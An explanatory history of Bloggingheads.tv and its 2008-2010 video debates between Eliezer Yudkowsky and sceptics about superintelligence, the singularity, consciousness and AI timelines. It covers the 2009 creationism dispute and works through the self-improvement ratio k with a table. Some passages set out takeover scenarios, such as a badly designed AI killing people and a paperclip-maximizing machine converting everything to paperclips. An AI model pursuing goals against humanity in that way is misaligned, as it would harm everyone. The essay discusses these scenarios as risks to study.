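# Bloggingheads.tv and its early video debates on AI risk

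## How Bloggingheads.tv worked and how AI came onto it

Bloggingheads.tv was a website of long, unscripted video conversations about politics, science and ideas. The American journalists Robert Wright and Mickey Kaus launched it on 1 November 2005. Two people, usually in different cities, filmed themselves on webcams while they talked, and viewers saw them side by side on a split screen. The site called these recordings "diavlogs", from "dialogue" and "video blog". Most were about American politics, but between 2008 and 2010 several featured Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. He argued that people could one day build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and that doing so carelessly could end very badly. His partners were, in order, the science journalist John Horgan, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the complexity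 theorist Scott Aaronson, the statistician Andrew Gelman and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci.

### Two webcams and a telephone

The site grew out of phone calls between Wright and Kaus, who had both written for *The New Republic* in the 1990s and kept arguing afterwards. In *Two Bloggers Set Up a Web Site To Go Head to Head*, a November 2006 profile in The New York Sun, Kaus said these talks were more useful than anything he wrote. At first Wright and Kaus were the only speakers, with Kaus in California and Wright in New Jersey. On its history page, Bloggingheads.tv lists the engineer Greg Dingle as a third co-founder and claims to have been the first website devoted to split-screen video dialogues about politics and ideas.

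Bloggingheads.tv recorded its conversations using a crude technique. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2007) explained in *From blogger to blogginghead* that each speaker stared into a computer camera and talked to the other by telephone, and both then uploaded their recordings. Zimmer enjoyed the unpaid work but found it hard to treat a lens as a human face, and the mobile phone lines crackled. Aaronson later apologized to readers for not noticing that the sun would set during his conversation with Yudkowsky.

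According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Econ prof Loury takes on the blogosphere* (2007), the site's operators picked the pairs, and the two speakers then agreed on the topics and length. Regular contributors could also invite their own partners, as Horgan did with Zimmer. This loose arrangement let unusual guests onto the site and led to trouble in 2009.

Below each video was a list of short topic titles with times, and clicking a title took the viewer to that point. The page for a conversation between Wright and the writer Andrew Sullivan, which Bloggingheads.tv (2007) posted on New Year's Day, lists six topics, from Sullivan's apology over Iraq at 45 seconds to Wright's attempt to cheer him up at 41 minutes. Viewers could also make "dingalinks", named after Dingle, which pointed to any moment in a recording. The audience consisted largely of people who read and wrote blogs. With a dingalink,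 a blogger could answer thirty seconds of speech much as one answers a paragraph of text, and readers did not have to sit through an hour of video to find the disputed sentence.

Wright and Kaus thought talk would work better than text. Wright thought it was harder to be snide to a person than to a printed page. Kaus thought that bloggers who mostly link to their friends lose touch with objections, and that having to persuade someone in real time would force them to face a few. A blogger at Discover wrote during the 2009 dispute that the producers preferred some disagreement, but that in practice most diavlogs were not very adversarial.

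The site drew about 150,000 visitors a month by late 2006. In January 2007 Bob Rosencrans, a cable television pioneer and the founding chairman of the public-affairs channel C-SPAN, agreed to fund it along with a loose network of other backers, and the site used the money to add many more speakers and shows. On 24 October 2007 it reached an arrangement with *The New York Times*, which showed selected segments in the video section of its website, under Opinion. The first, according to Adweek's *bloggingheads.tv, Times Sign Content-Sharing Agreement*, was a debate between David Corn of *The Nation* and James Pinkerton of Fox News about religion in sports and politics. The article said the site had some of the best debates online but one of the worst designs.

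### Yudkowsky and the word "singularity"

In 2008 Yudkowsky was in his late twenties and had no university degree. In 2000 he had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research group funded by donations, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It focused mainly on how to build a smarter-than-human AI whose goals would be good for people. Yudkowsky held that good goals would not come automatically with intelligence, so someone had to work out beforehand how to put them in. Most of his readers knew him from *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors in human reasoning where he and the economist Robin Hanson both wrote. The two held a long written debate there in late 2008 about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive.

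There were few outlets for this subject. In September 2007 Yudkowsky explained it on Coast to Coast AM, an American late-night radio show better known for UFOs and the paranormal. The show's summary, *Artificial Intelligence & The Singularity* (2007), describes him as self-taught and says he used "the Singularity" to mean the technological creation of the first smarter-than-human intelligence. He was sceptical of estimates that put powerful AI between 2020 and 2030, because nobody yet understood the human mind well enough. According to the summary, he also expected such AIs to be ethical, which is hard to reconcile with the Institute's purpose, since it would have had little to do if machines were going to be ethical anyway.

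"Singularity" was a slippery word by then, and in 2007 Yudkowsky separated three senses of it that people kept running together.

One is accelerating change, the view that progress compounds because technology helps to make further technology. In the boldest version, progress compounds so regularly that one can extend the curve to predict dates. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known defender of this view. An earlier source is the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 recollection of a talk with John von Neumann about technological progress that kept speeding up and seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history.

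In another sense, which goes back to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the singularity is a limit on prediction. To predict in detail what a much smarter mind will do, a person would have to be about as smart as that mind. Once such minds shape events, we can't foresee what follows, much as an observer outside a black hole can't see inside it.

The British statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at it could design a better machine or improve itself. The improved version would be better still at making the next improvement. Whether this process accelerates or gradually stops depends on how much each gain in ability helps with the next.

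The modest versions of these ideas can all be true together, but the bold ones contradict each other. Someone who extrapolates a curve to predict the events of 2045 is making predictions about a period that Vinge says can't be predicted. An intelligence explosion also doesn't require steady acceleration beforehand. It could follow decades of slow progress and then outpace every extrapolated curve. Yudkowsky defended the intelligence explosion, so evidence that computer chips were about to stop improving, for example, would weaken Kurzweil's case much more than his. Opponents often set out to criticize one of these ideas but criticized another, and the labels added to the confusion. MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) announced the Institute's volunteer-made transcript of the conversation with Pigliucci under the heading of the intelligence explosion, but described the conversation as a discussion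 of whether a technological singularity was plausible.

### Science Saturday and Percontations

AI came onto the site through its science programs. The main one was Science Saturday, a weekly dialogue that ended in December 2011. Its regular hosts were Horgan and another science writer, George Johnson, who talked to each other or to a guest. The geneticist Craig Venter, the philosopher David Chalmers, and Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who hoped to defeat ageing, all appeared on it. Its viewers were therefore used to hearing people make large, sincere claims about the future.

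Percontations was a separate series, and Bloggingheads.tv still lists it separately among its archived programs. Two of Yudkowsky's dialogues belonged to it. His 2009 dialogue with Aaronson was titled "Percontations: Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Mechanics", and his dialogue with Gelman was titled "Percontations: The Nature of Probability". Gelman (2009) linked to the latter in *My blogginghead* on 12 October 2009.

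The other three were probably Science Saturday episodes. Horgan was one of the program's two hosts when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, a conversation he later wrote "didn't go well" in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The Lanier dialogue, more than 84 minutes long, was online by Sunday 2 November 2008, when a blogger recommended it in *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence*. That date is consistent with a Saturday release. Little besides its subject suggests that Pigliucci's dialogue, from 2010, was a Science Saturday episode.

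These recordings brought Yudkowsky's arguments to people who did not already read him. In the discussion under *BHTV Jaron Lanier and Yudkowsky*, one commenter said he was a first-time visitor from Bloggingheads who had expected to side with Lanier but found Lanier's reasoning circular. One comment is weak evidence of influence, but it shows that Bloggingheads brought Yudkowsky at least one new reader.

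Some viewers of the Aaronson dialogue were more interested in who had paid for it. It carried a credit to the Templeton Foundation, a charity that funds work on science, religion and what it calls life's big questions. Many scientists distrusted the foundation for mixing science and religion. Wright confirmed on 1 September 2009 that Templeton had paid for a four-month series of weekly shows on human nature and "various cosmic issues". He did not name the series, but his description fits Percontations. Together with the credit, this makes it almost certain that Templeton sponsored at least part of that series. Wright also said that the funding was over. Gelman's episode appeared some six weeks after that statement, so either the series continued after the grant ended or the episode was left over from it.

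### The creationism dispute of 2009

Wright was discussing Templeton because the site was losing four of its best-known science contributors. The quarrel began in August 2009 with a Science Saturday episode, "Inside the Mind of a Creationist", in which Ronald Numbers, a historian of creationism, talked with Paul Nelson, who believes the Earth is only thousands of years old. Nelson was a fellow of the Discovery Institute, the main American organization behind intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer's work that evolution cannot explain.

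Critics disagreed about how bad this was. *Bloggingheads' business plan* (2009), a post on the pro-evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, said that Numbers had defended science fairly well and objected mainly to the Science Saturday slot, since the episode contained hardly any science. Zimmer (2009) complained in *Bloggingheads and the Old Challenges of New Tools* that nobody had challenged Nelson on the age of the Earth. After some emails, David Killoren, who ran Science Saturday, and the unhappy scientists agreed to call the episode a failed experiment.

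Then, on 26 August, the site posted a conversation, outside its Science Saturday series, between the linguist John McWhorter and Michael Behe, a biochemist and the best-known scientific advocate of intelligent design. McWhorter had proposed the pairing. He called Behe's latest book "absolutely shattering" and did not challenge him. The video was removed within hours, and a notice said that McWhorter felt it represented nobody involved "usefully" and had asked for its removal. A recollection on The Panda's Thumb has the video staying up for a few days first, but Christianity Today's *Boycotting Bloggingheads* (2009) and *Access Research Network's top ten media-related intelligent design stories for 2009 #7* (2010), on the intelligent-design blog Post-Darwinist, both say it was removed the same day. Wright restored it four days later, when he learned of the removal. The site withdrew only the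 Behe conversation, not the Nelson episode that had set off the first complaints.

Behe took the removal as proof that the subject could not be discussed, and one of his supporters spoke of "Stalinism". The physicist Sean Carroll pointed out that none of the scientists had asked for it. Carroll and Zimmer both quit after a conference call with Wright and his staff on 31 August. The astronomer Phil Plait and the biologist PZ Myers followed within days.

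Carroll gave the fullest account of his reasons in *Bye to Bloggingheads* (Preposterous Universe, 2009). He argued that viewers who don't know a subject well enough to judge the speakers have to trust the site to invite only people worth hearing, and that each crank it invites reduces that trust. He had no objection to a believer in intelligent design talking about theology, or to scholars discussing the movement as a social fact. He objected to discussions of its scientific merits with people who believed it had some. Wright had asked him whether he would refuse to appear on a television network until it promised never to interview a creationist. Carroll answered that Bloggingheads was more like a single program than a network, so appearing on it associated a speaker with the brand.

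Zimmer had a stricter rule, that everyone in a forum about science should rely on peer-reviewed work that bears directly on the question. Plait, in *Bloggingheads*, was angrier and less exact. He wrote that the site had let creationists talk to people who basically supported them and had called the result science. He conflated two episodes. Numbers argued back in the one labeled science, and the one with an admiring host did not carry that label. Myers complained of soft interviews that made cranks look reasonable.

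Wright replied in a long comment under Carroll's post and in a 75-minute recorded discussion. He said that staff had arranged both diavlogs without his knowledge, and that he certainly wouldn't have approved both and probably would have approved neither. The one with Behe broke a guideline he had given more than a year earlier, that Behe should appear only opposite a real expert in the relevant biology. Wright doubted that a good pairing existed, because most such conversations would lose a lay audience, though he could think of one exception, a debate with Richard Dawkins. He said staff would now clear such bookings with him. He would not promise to keep creationists off the site permanently, because he could imagine questioning them himself about their religious motives.

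This answered Myers and Plait better than it answered Carroll. Wright's rule allowed a dubious claim on the air if someone competent was there to test it. Carroll objected to the choice of guest, and wrote that having an expert interrogate a creationist would not have made much difference to him. He also denied having asked for any pledge. He had wanted Wright to say that viewers could expect that neither speaker would be a crackpot, and he concluded that Wright did not agree. Zimmer rejected Wright's claim that he and Carroll had misdescribed the call.

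In the comments on Aaronson's blog post *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a reader soon extended the matter to AI, asking why advocates of the singularity had not outraged other Bloggingheads contributors as creationists had. The reader noted that Horgan himself had more or less called these advocates a technology cult.

The question was fair, and the answer depends on whose standard one applies. Zimmer's would have excluded much of what Yudkowsky said, since he argued mostly from his own essays and there was very little peer-reviewed work on superintelligence to cite. The dialogues easily meet Wright's standard, because Lanier and Aaronson knew computing, Pigliucci knew philosophy and biology, and none of them was there to flatter Yudkowsky. Carroll's test is harder to apply. Biologists had examined the creationists' claims and found them false, but Yudkowsky was making forecasts about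 machines nobody had built, and computer scientists could call those forecasts far-fetched but could not yet check them. Aaronson thought the questions important enough to debate and did not doubt Yudkowsky's ability. A little earlier in the thread, when another reader found Yudkowsky condescending, Aaronson had used the creationist comparison in reverse. He wrote that anyone who thought the singularity was as settled as evolution would sound as exasperated as a scientist talking to a creationist. Aaronson added that he did not share Yudkowsky's view that it was settled.

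Horgan did not support intelligent design and found Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines preposterous, but he was willing to argue about both. He told Christianity Today that intelligent design would need answering for as long as it had influence. He had already argued with Yudkowsky on the site in 2008.

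## Horgan, Lanier and Pigliucci: is the singularity a faith, and can a machine think?

### John Horgan and the charge of religion

Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, before the other sceptics did, and told him that the singularity looked like an apocalyptic religion. He made the same case that June in an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* (2008), in which he mentioned his grey hair and bad knee and admitted that he would love to believe the singularity was near.

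Horgan did not believe it, because neuroscientists have not cracked the neural code, the rules by which the firing of nerve cells carries thoughts and memories. His essay *The consciousness conundrum* (2008) also cited the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman's point that every brain is unique and keeps changing with experience. If so, it would be exceedingly hard to extract a mind from its brain and move it to another medium, according to the summary in IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* Horgan concluded that people who expected this soon were not following the science, and he attributed their belief to a yearning for transcendence. The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) quoted a passage in which he called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and repeated the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase for it, "the rapture for nerds". Horgan wanted engineers and scientists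 to work on poverty, nuclear proliferation and climate change instead.

Horgan had Kurzweil in mind. The two debated at the 2008 Singularity Summit, which Horgan described in his Scientific American article *Singularity Schtick* as a revival meeting for the faithful. Kurzweil hoped to live for hundreds of years and to resurrect his father. He also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that geneticists and neuroscientists kept finding more complexity, and that ten years after its first draft, the human genome had brought few medical advances.

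Yudkowsky held few of these views. Horgan later admitted that their conversation went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple. He tried again with an email interview for Scientific American, which MIRI's *John Horgan interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2016) announced that March, and asked how Yudkowsky's views differed from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky listed many differences. He didn't think anyone could predict when AI would arrive from the progress of computer chips, since AI was a software problem. He didn't expect people to merge with machines on the way to superhuman intelligence. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, which is close to the opposite of accelerating change. He had also stopped using the word "singularity" because people had given it too many incompatible meanings.

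So Horgan's premise about the neural code, the most scientific part of his case, mostly doesn't count against Yudkowsky's view. It is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon copy a person's mind into a computer, but a poor reason to doubt AI in general unless the only way to build an intelligent machine is to imitate the brain in detail. Yudkowsky compared the first strong AIs to the first airplanes, which didn't look like birds. An engineer has to understand how a wing pushes air down but can ignore most of bird biology. He was right about this. Programs that learn from huge amounts of text and other data now solve many kinds of problems, though nobody has cracked the neural code.

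The religion charge was the part viewers remembered. One commenter on Yudkowsky's blog called Horgan a sloppy thinker but thought he had beaten Yudkowsky if the debate was about the credibility of AI research. The commenter warned Yudkowsky that he would hear the religion charge again and needed an answer.

In 2016 Horgan asked Yudkowsky why he was wrong to call the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. Some people will be escapist whatever the truth about computer science, so their escapism is hardly evidence about it. For example, if there is a 95% chance of finding escapist believers whether or not superintelligence is possible, then finding them doesn't change the odds that it is. Yudkowsky's own illustration was a goblin in the closet. People should disbelieve in the goblin because they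 have looked in the closet, not because believing in goblins is childish.

Horgan accepted half of this principle. In *Singularity Schtick* he objected to the suggestion that the singularity deserves respect because clever, successful people believe in it. He wrote that he knew clever Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. By the same reasoning, believers' longing for the singularity doesn't refute it. Their longing does weaken their testimony, so someone whose only argument for superintelligence is that enthusiasts sound confident should trust them less on learning how much they want it to be true.

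The charge that the singularity is a faith has also been applied to opposite beliefs. Horgan used it to explain hope, and it fitted Kurzweil well. Yudkowsky, however, told Horgan that good outcomes were not the default and that it was false to tell people they were headed for wonderful times. A 2025 essay in the New Statesman nevertheless traces Yudkowsky's views to a similar root. It finds throughout his work the complaint that the world is not good because people die, and it cites the critic Frank Kermode's idea that stories of apocalypse are a very human way of giving events a plot. This may be true of Yudkowsky. But if the same diagnosis fits both him, who expects everyone to die, and Kurzweil, who expects to live for centuries, it can't help anyone choose between their forecasts.

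### The k argument

Yudkowsky wanted Horgan to consider instead how much further improvement each gain makes possible once an AI can improve itself. This can be written as k, the size of the next gain divided by the size of the last one. If a gain of 10 units leads to another of 8, k is 0.8.

With a constant k, the gains form a geometric series, and the total after n rounds is 10 × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k). When k is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on, and the total approaches 10 / (1 − 0.8), or 50, but never exceeds it. When k is 1.2, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4, 17.28 and so on, and the total grows without limit. When k is exactly 1, every round adds 10.

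| Rounds | Total gain, k = 0.8 | Total gain, k = 1 | Total gain, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.4 | 30 | 36.4 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 100 | 259.6 |
| 20 | 49.4 | 200 | 1,866.9 |
| 30 | 49.9 | 300 | 11,818.8 |

After three rounds, an observer could hardly tell these cases apart. After thirty rounds, one AI has stalled and another has gained more than two hundred times as much. Yudkowsky called the stall a fizzle, and the runaway case is Good's intelligence explosion.

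No real process would keep k fixed for ever, but Yudkowsky only needed it to stay above 1 long enough for the AI to reach superintelligence. Suppose k is 1.2 for the first ten gains and 0.8 from then on. The AI gains about 260 units before the drop and about 206 after it, for a total of about 466. Whether that counts as an explosion depends on how far above the starting point superintelligence lies, which nobody knew. Even a fizzle can be impressive, since if k is 0.8 from the start, the total gain is still five times the first one. The value of k also sets only the size of each gain, and a round might take an afternoon or ten years.

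Yudkowsky thought there were already clues about k. If human ability were a natural ceiling, work on computer chess should have brought shrinking returns once programs passed the best players, and he said it hadn't. He also argued that a designer doesn't have to be smarter than what it designs. Otherwise, he said, "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist." Natural selection has no intelligence, and it produced people.

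Others had told Yudkowsky that human intelligence might be near the point where further improvement gets too difficult. He replied that, according to population genetics, a mutation that brings only a very small advantage tends not to spread through a whole species, so the long series of changes that produced the human brain must have kept bringing larger advantages. Humans also didn't need exponentially bigger brains than chimpanzees, and von Neumann's head was roughly ordinary in size. Yudkowsky thought the brain's hardware left plenty of room for improvement too. Its signals travel at about a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse, a junction between nerve cells, gives off around a million times the minimum heat that physics allows. He saw no reason to think the brain's software was any closer to perfect.

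This is decent evidence against a ceiling at the human level but much weaker evidence that k is above 1. Programmers and faster chips improved chess programs, which didn't rewrite themselves, and natural selection didn't become more effective as brains grew. In both cases the source of improvement was separate from the thing being improved, whereas k describes what happens when the gains go back into the source. The distance to a physical limit is also a poor guide to how hard it is to cover. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and some later ones have to wait for experiments or new chip factories, which a smarter program can't always speed up. Both are reasons to expect a lower k. Yudkowsky himself said that this was "not a simple debate". He had no graph of progress towards the point where self-improvement takes off, and he concluded that nobody could know whether it was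 near or far. Once an AI takes a real part in AI research, people can estimate k from measurements instead of analogies.

Horgan's complaint about distraction depends on the same uncertainty. Yudkowsky granted that in a world without superintelligence his institute's work would come to nothing, and donors could have bought mosquito nets with the money. He thought it far more probable that we live in a world where people buy the nets and a badly designed AI later kills the children they saved. Horgan's complaint is sound if superintelligence is very unlikely, but he needs a separate argument to show that.

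### Jaron Lanier and Clippy

Lanier, who had helped pioneer virtual reality, approached the subject from the software business in his dialogue of November 2008. *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the dialogue's topic list, which includes whether people are machines, whether there is anything but quarks, and what is wrong with the IQ test. The list ends with the "ideology" of AI research and Clippy as its purest expression. Clippy was the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office that popped up, guessed what the user was trying to do and offered help that few people wanted.

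Lanier's case is harder to set out than Horgan's because he repeatedly declined to state it as a list of claims. It seems to go roughly like this. Programmers who believe that computers can think, or soon will, write programs that falsely appear to understand their users, and these are worse than programs that people control as tools. No experiment can settle whether a machine has a mind. When evidence can't settle a question, it makes sense to choose the attitude with the better results. Engineers should therefore drop the idea of AI.

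Yudkowsky took the word "religion" as an accusation of error and wanted to know which of his beliefs was false. Early on he asked whether Lanier could name anything untrue that he believed anyway. It is a good question for a pragmatist, because someone who holds a belief for its usefulness will answer differently from someone who holds it because it is true. Lanier wouldn't accept the terms, laughed a good deal, and said he had been having this discussion for decades. Yudkowsky wrote afterwards that he had ended up interviewing Lanier more than debating him, and that he had been "a little too reluctant to interrupt".

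The premise about bad software is plausible as a point about design, though Clippy alone is thin evidence for it. It doesn't establish the conclusion Yudkowsky cared about, because a belief can have bad effects on the people who hold it and still be true. If a superintelligence is possible and dangerous, engineers who stop believing in it do nothing to stop somebody else from building one. One viewer made this objection by asking in disbelief whether we shouldn't build superintelligent machines because of Clippy. The premise that experiments can't settle whether a machine has a mind holds up better, but only if "mind" means conscious experience, since people can test whether a program solves problems.

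Most commenters on Yudkowsky's blog sided with him and found Lanier evasive and his arguments circular. Several resented the laughter, which one described as a way of dismissing a question as silly without answering it. Others thought it odd that Lanier accused anyone else of religion when he considered consciousness beyond explanation.

A minority thought Yudkowsky and his readers had misread Lanier. One commenter, who had met Lanier more than a decade earlier, took his laughter as the politeness of a frustrated man who had realized that he and Yudkowsky shared almost no premises. Another told Yudkowsky that he had lost, person to person, and should revise his views. A harsher critic said that Yudkowsky lacked the mathematics for an engineering problem and that his big arguments rested on imagined evidence.

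One of these readers gave Lanier a better argument than he had made on the air. In this reader's view, Lanier meant that science works best with one unknown surrounded by many known things, and that anyone who takes on a question made mostly of unknowns ends up reasoning in a way that looks religious, even if each step seems sensible. Yudkowsky's demand for a false belief failed because Lanier wasn't claiming that any particular belief of his was false. The argument has some force as a criticism of method, since k was such an unknown. It supports caution about confident forecasts, but not the opposite forecast that nothing much will happen, which rests on the same unknowns.

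Another commenter tried to defend Lanier's view of consciousness. Someone who can't write a large number as the sum of three primes should still suspect that the primes exist, but trying to do the same for North Dakota is a different sort of mistake, because North Dakota isn't a number. The commenter suggested that trying to explain consciousness scientifically might be a mistake of the second sort. Science explains objects, and consciousness is that by which we perceive objects, so science's successes elsewhere are no guide to consciousness. The commenter wasn't sure of this argument but thought it coherent. Even if it is right, it doesn't affect Yudkowsky's main concern, because an AI could outwit people whether or not it felt anything.

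The dialogue won Yudkowsky some readers. Besides the newcomer from Bloggingheads who had expected to agree with Lanier, one commenter said they would now read him regularly and suggested that he talk to Wright next. The blogger who copied out the topic list thought everyone should watch, despite finding Yudkowsky "wildly optimistic" about how soon AI would come. The same post reprinted the blogger's earlier column, which gave Kurzweil's dates of 2030 and 2045 and treated the intelligence explosion as Kurzweil's idea, conflating Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as Horgan had.

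### Massimo Pigliucci and the missing sugar

Pigliucci, a philosopher who had also trained as a biologist, talked with Yudkowsky in May 2010. Their episode in the Science Saturday series, "Science Saturday: The Great Singularity Debate", covered the singularity less than its title suggested. Yudkowsky began with his three definitions, and Pigliucci soon moved the conversation from intelligence to consciousness. MIRI describes the dialogue in its list of transcripts as being about consciousness and uploading.

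Pigliucci repeatedly compared consciousness to photosynthesis. The blog post *consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013) reproduces the analogy from the transcript. Scientists understand photosynthesis very well, both as chemistry and as a logical process, and they can simulate the reactions on a computer. But the simulation will never produce sugar, because photosynthesis depends on "the actual physical particular implementation" as well as on its logical structure. Pigliucci thought consciousness was the same kind of biological process. If so, even a perfect computer simulation of a brain would not be conscious.

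Yudkowsky replied that a simulation of some things produces the real thing. A simulated plant makes only simulated sugar, but a simulated calculator that adds two and two gets a real four. He thought intelligence was like arithmetic in this respect. He argued that a program that can solve a broad enough range of problems is intelligent, and that it makes no sense to add that it might only be simulating intelligence. He thought the same was very probably true of consciousness.

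He was right about intelligence, and the analogy fails. If a program designs a new drug, a chemist can make it, whatever is or isn't going on inside the computer. In the comments under the 2013 post, a reader named Richard argued that if a computer can behave just as a human brain does, it can do what human brains do, including design AI systems. He thought Pigliucci seemed to deny at first that a computer could behave that way, and then to allow it. The blogger thought Pigliucci was agnostic and cared more about consciousness. On either reading, a simulation's failure to produce sugar is not an argument against an intelligence explosion.

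Neither man proved his case about consciousness. Comparing consciousness to photosynthesis assumes that the material matters, and comparing it to arithmetic assumes that it doesn't. Some of Yudkowsky's readers complained that his reply begged the question.

The blog post *consciousness is not like photosynthesis* tried to make a better argument. It said that a brain controls a body by sending signals, and that signals are information, which stays the same in any medium, just as a novel is the same in paperback or as an audiobook. Pigliucci objected that brains produce plenty of chemicals. The blogger agreed but said an electronic brain could do without them as long as something else did their job. In the comments, the blogger added an argument from evolution. If the laws of physics are computable, a computer could in principle simulate a brain and behave exactly as the brain does. A biological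 computer would therefore have been enough to run the body, and evolution would have had no need to produce consciousness if it were something beyond computation. Since we are conscious, consciousness probably comes with the computation.

Another commenter objected that evolution produces many side effects that serve no purpose, and that a clever brain made of nerve cells may simply be easier to build if it is conscious. In that case, a clever computer might lack consciousness even though every clever animal has it. The blogger conceded that the argument wasn't "ironclad" and claimed only that the conclusion was probable.

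The best-known argument against Pigliucci's position comes from Chalmers. In the version *The Singularity, Again* describes, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons with computer chips, a few at a time. Each chip responds to its neighbours just as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If silicon can't support consciousness, the person's consciousness must either vanish at some particular chip or fade gradually while the person goes on insisting that everything looks as vivid as ever. Both seem hard to believe, so the person with the silicon brain is probably conscious.

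Pigliucci could accept that consciousness would fade and say that our surprise at this proves nothing. He could also point out that the chips are real physical parts passing signals to one another, whereas a brain emulation is a description of those parts that a computer updates step by step. Someone who thinks the physical arrangement matters may accept that the silicon brain is conscious but deny that the software is. Chalmers's argument makes Pigliucci's view harder to hold but does not refute it.

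These disagreements matter for uploading, the idea that a person could survive by having a computer run an emulation of their brain. If Pigliucci is right, someone who gives up their body for an upload has died and left behind only a very good imitation. Yudkowsky's view of consciousness implies that the upload would be conscious, but leaves open whether it would be the original person or a copy. Horgan's point about the brain also applies, because an emulation has to capture the wiring of one particular brain, so its designer can't skip the details as an airplane designer skips feathers.

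Some viewers were startled to hear Pigliucci suggest that a mind might have to run on carbon. One of them commented with an argument for the idea based on speed, but called it feeble. Quantum computers can do certain calculations far faster than ordinary ones, and perhaps organic molecules allow some fast kind of computing that nobody has discovered. That would make carbon an engineering advantage, not a requirement for having a mind.

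Another viewer complained that Pigliucci imagined an AI examining its own goals and deciding to change them. Horgan had a similar hope. He told Yudkowsky in 2016 that he liked to think superintelligent beings would be nonviolent, because they would see that violence is stupid. Yudkowsky answered that an action can be stupid given what an agent wants, but its most basic wants can't be stupid in that sense. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible makes no mistake in reasoning when it turns everything into paperclips. It would need another goal to give it a reason to revise that one, and somebody would have to have built that other goal in. The danger Yudkowsky warned of depends on this point, but both sceptics passed over it more quickly than any other part of his case.

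Pigliucci did not change his mind. In January 2013 he called the singularity and related ideas "borderline pseudoscience" in *LessWrong on morality and logic* (Pigliucci, 2013), though he went on to discuss an essay by Yudkowsky on morality. Later that year he published two more posts against the idea that the mind is a kind of computation. One used John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols but understands none of it. The other drew on the philosopher Jack Copeland, who had pointed out that standard results about what computers can calculate don't show that a computer can do everything any physical machine can. The photosynthesis blogger accepted Copeland's point but thought it would help Pigliucci only if the laws of physics were not computable and the brain made use of that.

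## Aaronson, Hanson, Gelman and Frank: how soon, how fast, and how to reason about it

### Scott Aaronson's thousands of years

Aaronson disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about how soon superintelligence would arrive. Aaronson is a complexity theorist, someone who studies how much work a computer must do to solve a given kind of problem. In their 2009 dialogue, he readily granted that physics allows a superintelligence, but he expected it to take thousands of years, while Yudkowsky expected 10 to 100 years.

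Aaronson had explained his doubts a year earlier in an essay, *The Singularity Is Far*. Like Horgan, he was writing against Kurzweil, but his main reason for doubt applied to Yudkowsky as well. He drew it from P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Complexity theorists knew exactly what would count as an answer but had no idea how to find one. Aaronson chose not to spend his life on the problem because much easier questions had to be answered first, and nobody could answer those either. He thought human-level AI was in the same position, and that even the best researchers couldn't say anything useful about how far away it was.

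He also had some experience of AI. At twelve he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, meaning that it could pass for a person in conversation. He finished the user interface but got stuck on the subroutine for understanding the question. Later, at Cornell, he programmed robots to play football and learned a lot about getting them to pass a ball, but little about intelligence. He thought AI was making exciting progress but had a billion years of evolution to catch up on. If forced to guess, he would say human-level AI needed "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

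The rest of the essay was more about whether to worry than about dates. Aaronson thought a very distant goal might turn out to be the wrong goal, and that enough clever people were already thinking about this one. He also cited the Doomsday Argument. If humanity had a vast future, nearly all humans would live in it, so it would be odd for us to find ourselves at the very beginning. He took this only as a reason to doubt optimistic forecasts. It counts against Kurzweil's billions of glorious years but not against Yudkowsky's fear that AI would cut the future short.

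Yudkowsky replied in the comments under the essay that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was hard and far away. He said airplanes and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a hundred years off, and still did when they were five years off. Astronomers know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, so they can be fairly sure that there is no shortcut, but he thought nobody knew enough about intelligence to say the same of AI.

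Aaronson's fog metaphor supports this reply, because if nobody can see how far away the top is, nobody can know that it is millennia away. Suppose someone with no information gives equal chances to AI arriving in 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 years and 1,000 to 10,000 years. That person must still allow a one-in-three chance that AI will arrive within a century, which is enough to worry about. But ignorance doesn't justify Yudkowsky's estimate of one to ten decades either, since that is only the nearest of three equally likely ranges.

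Two other readers found weak points in the essay. Michael Vassar, who later ran the Singularity Institute, could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress and essentially none that had taken millennia. Mitchell Porter thought Yudkowsky was already following Aaronson's advice to replace a huge question with smaller, exact ones. Porter reasoned that if people and machines each had a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by desirability, building a safe AI would mean giving the first superintelligence a function that had the right relation to everyone else's. He admitted that human minds probably don't divide up so neatly.

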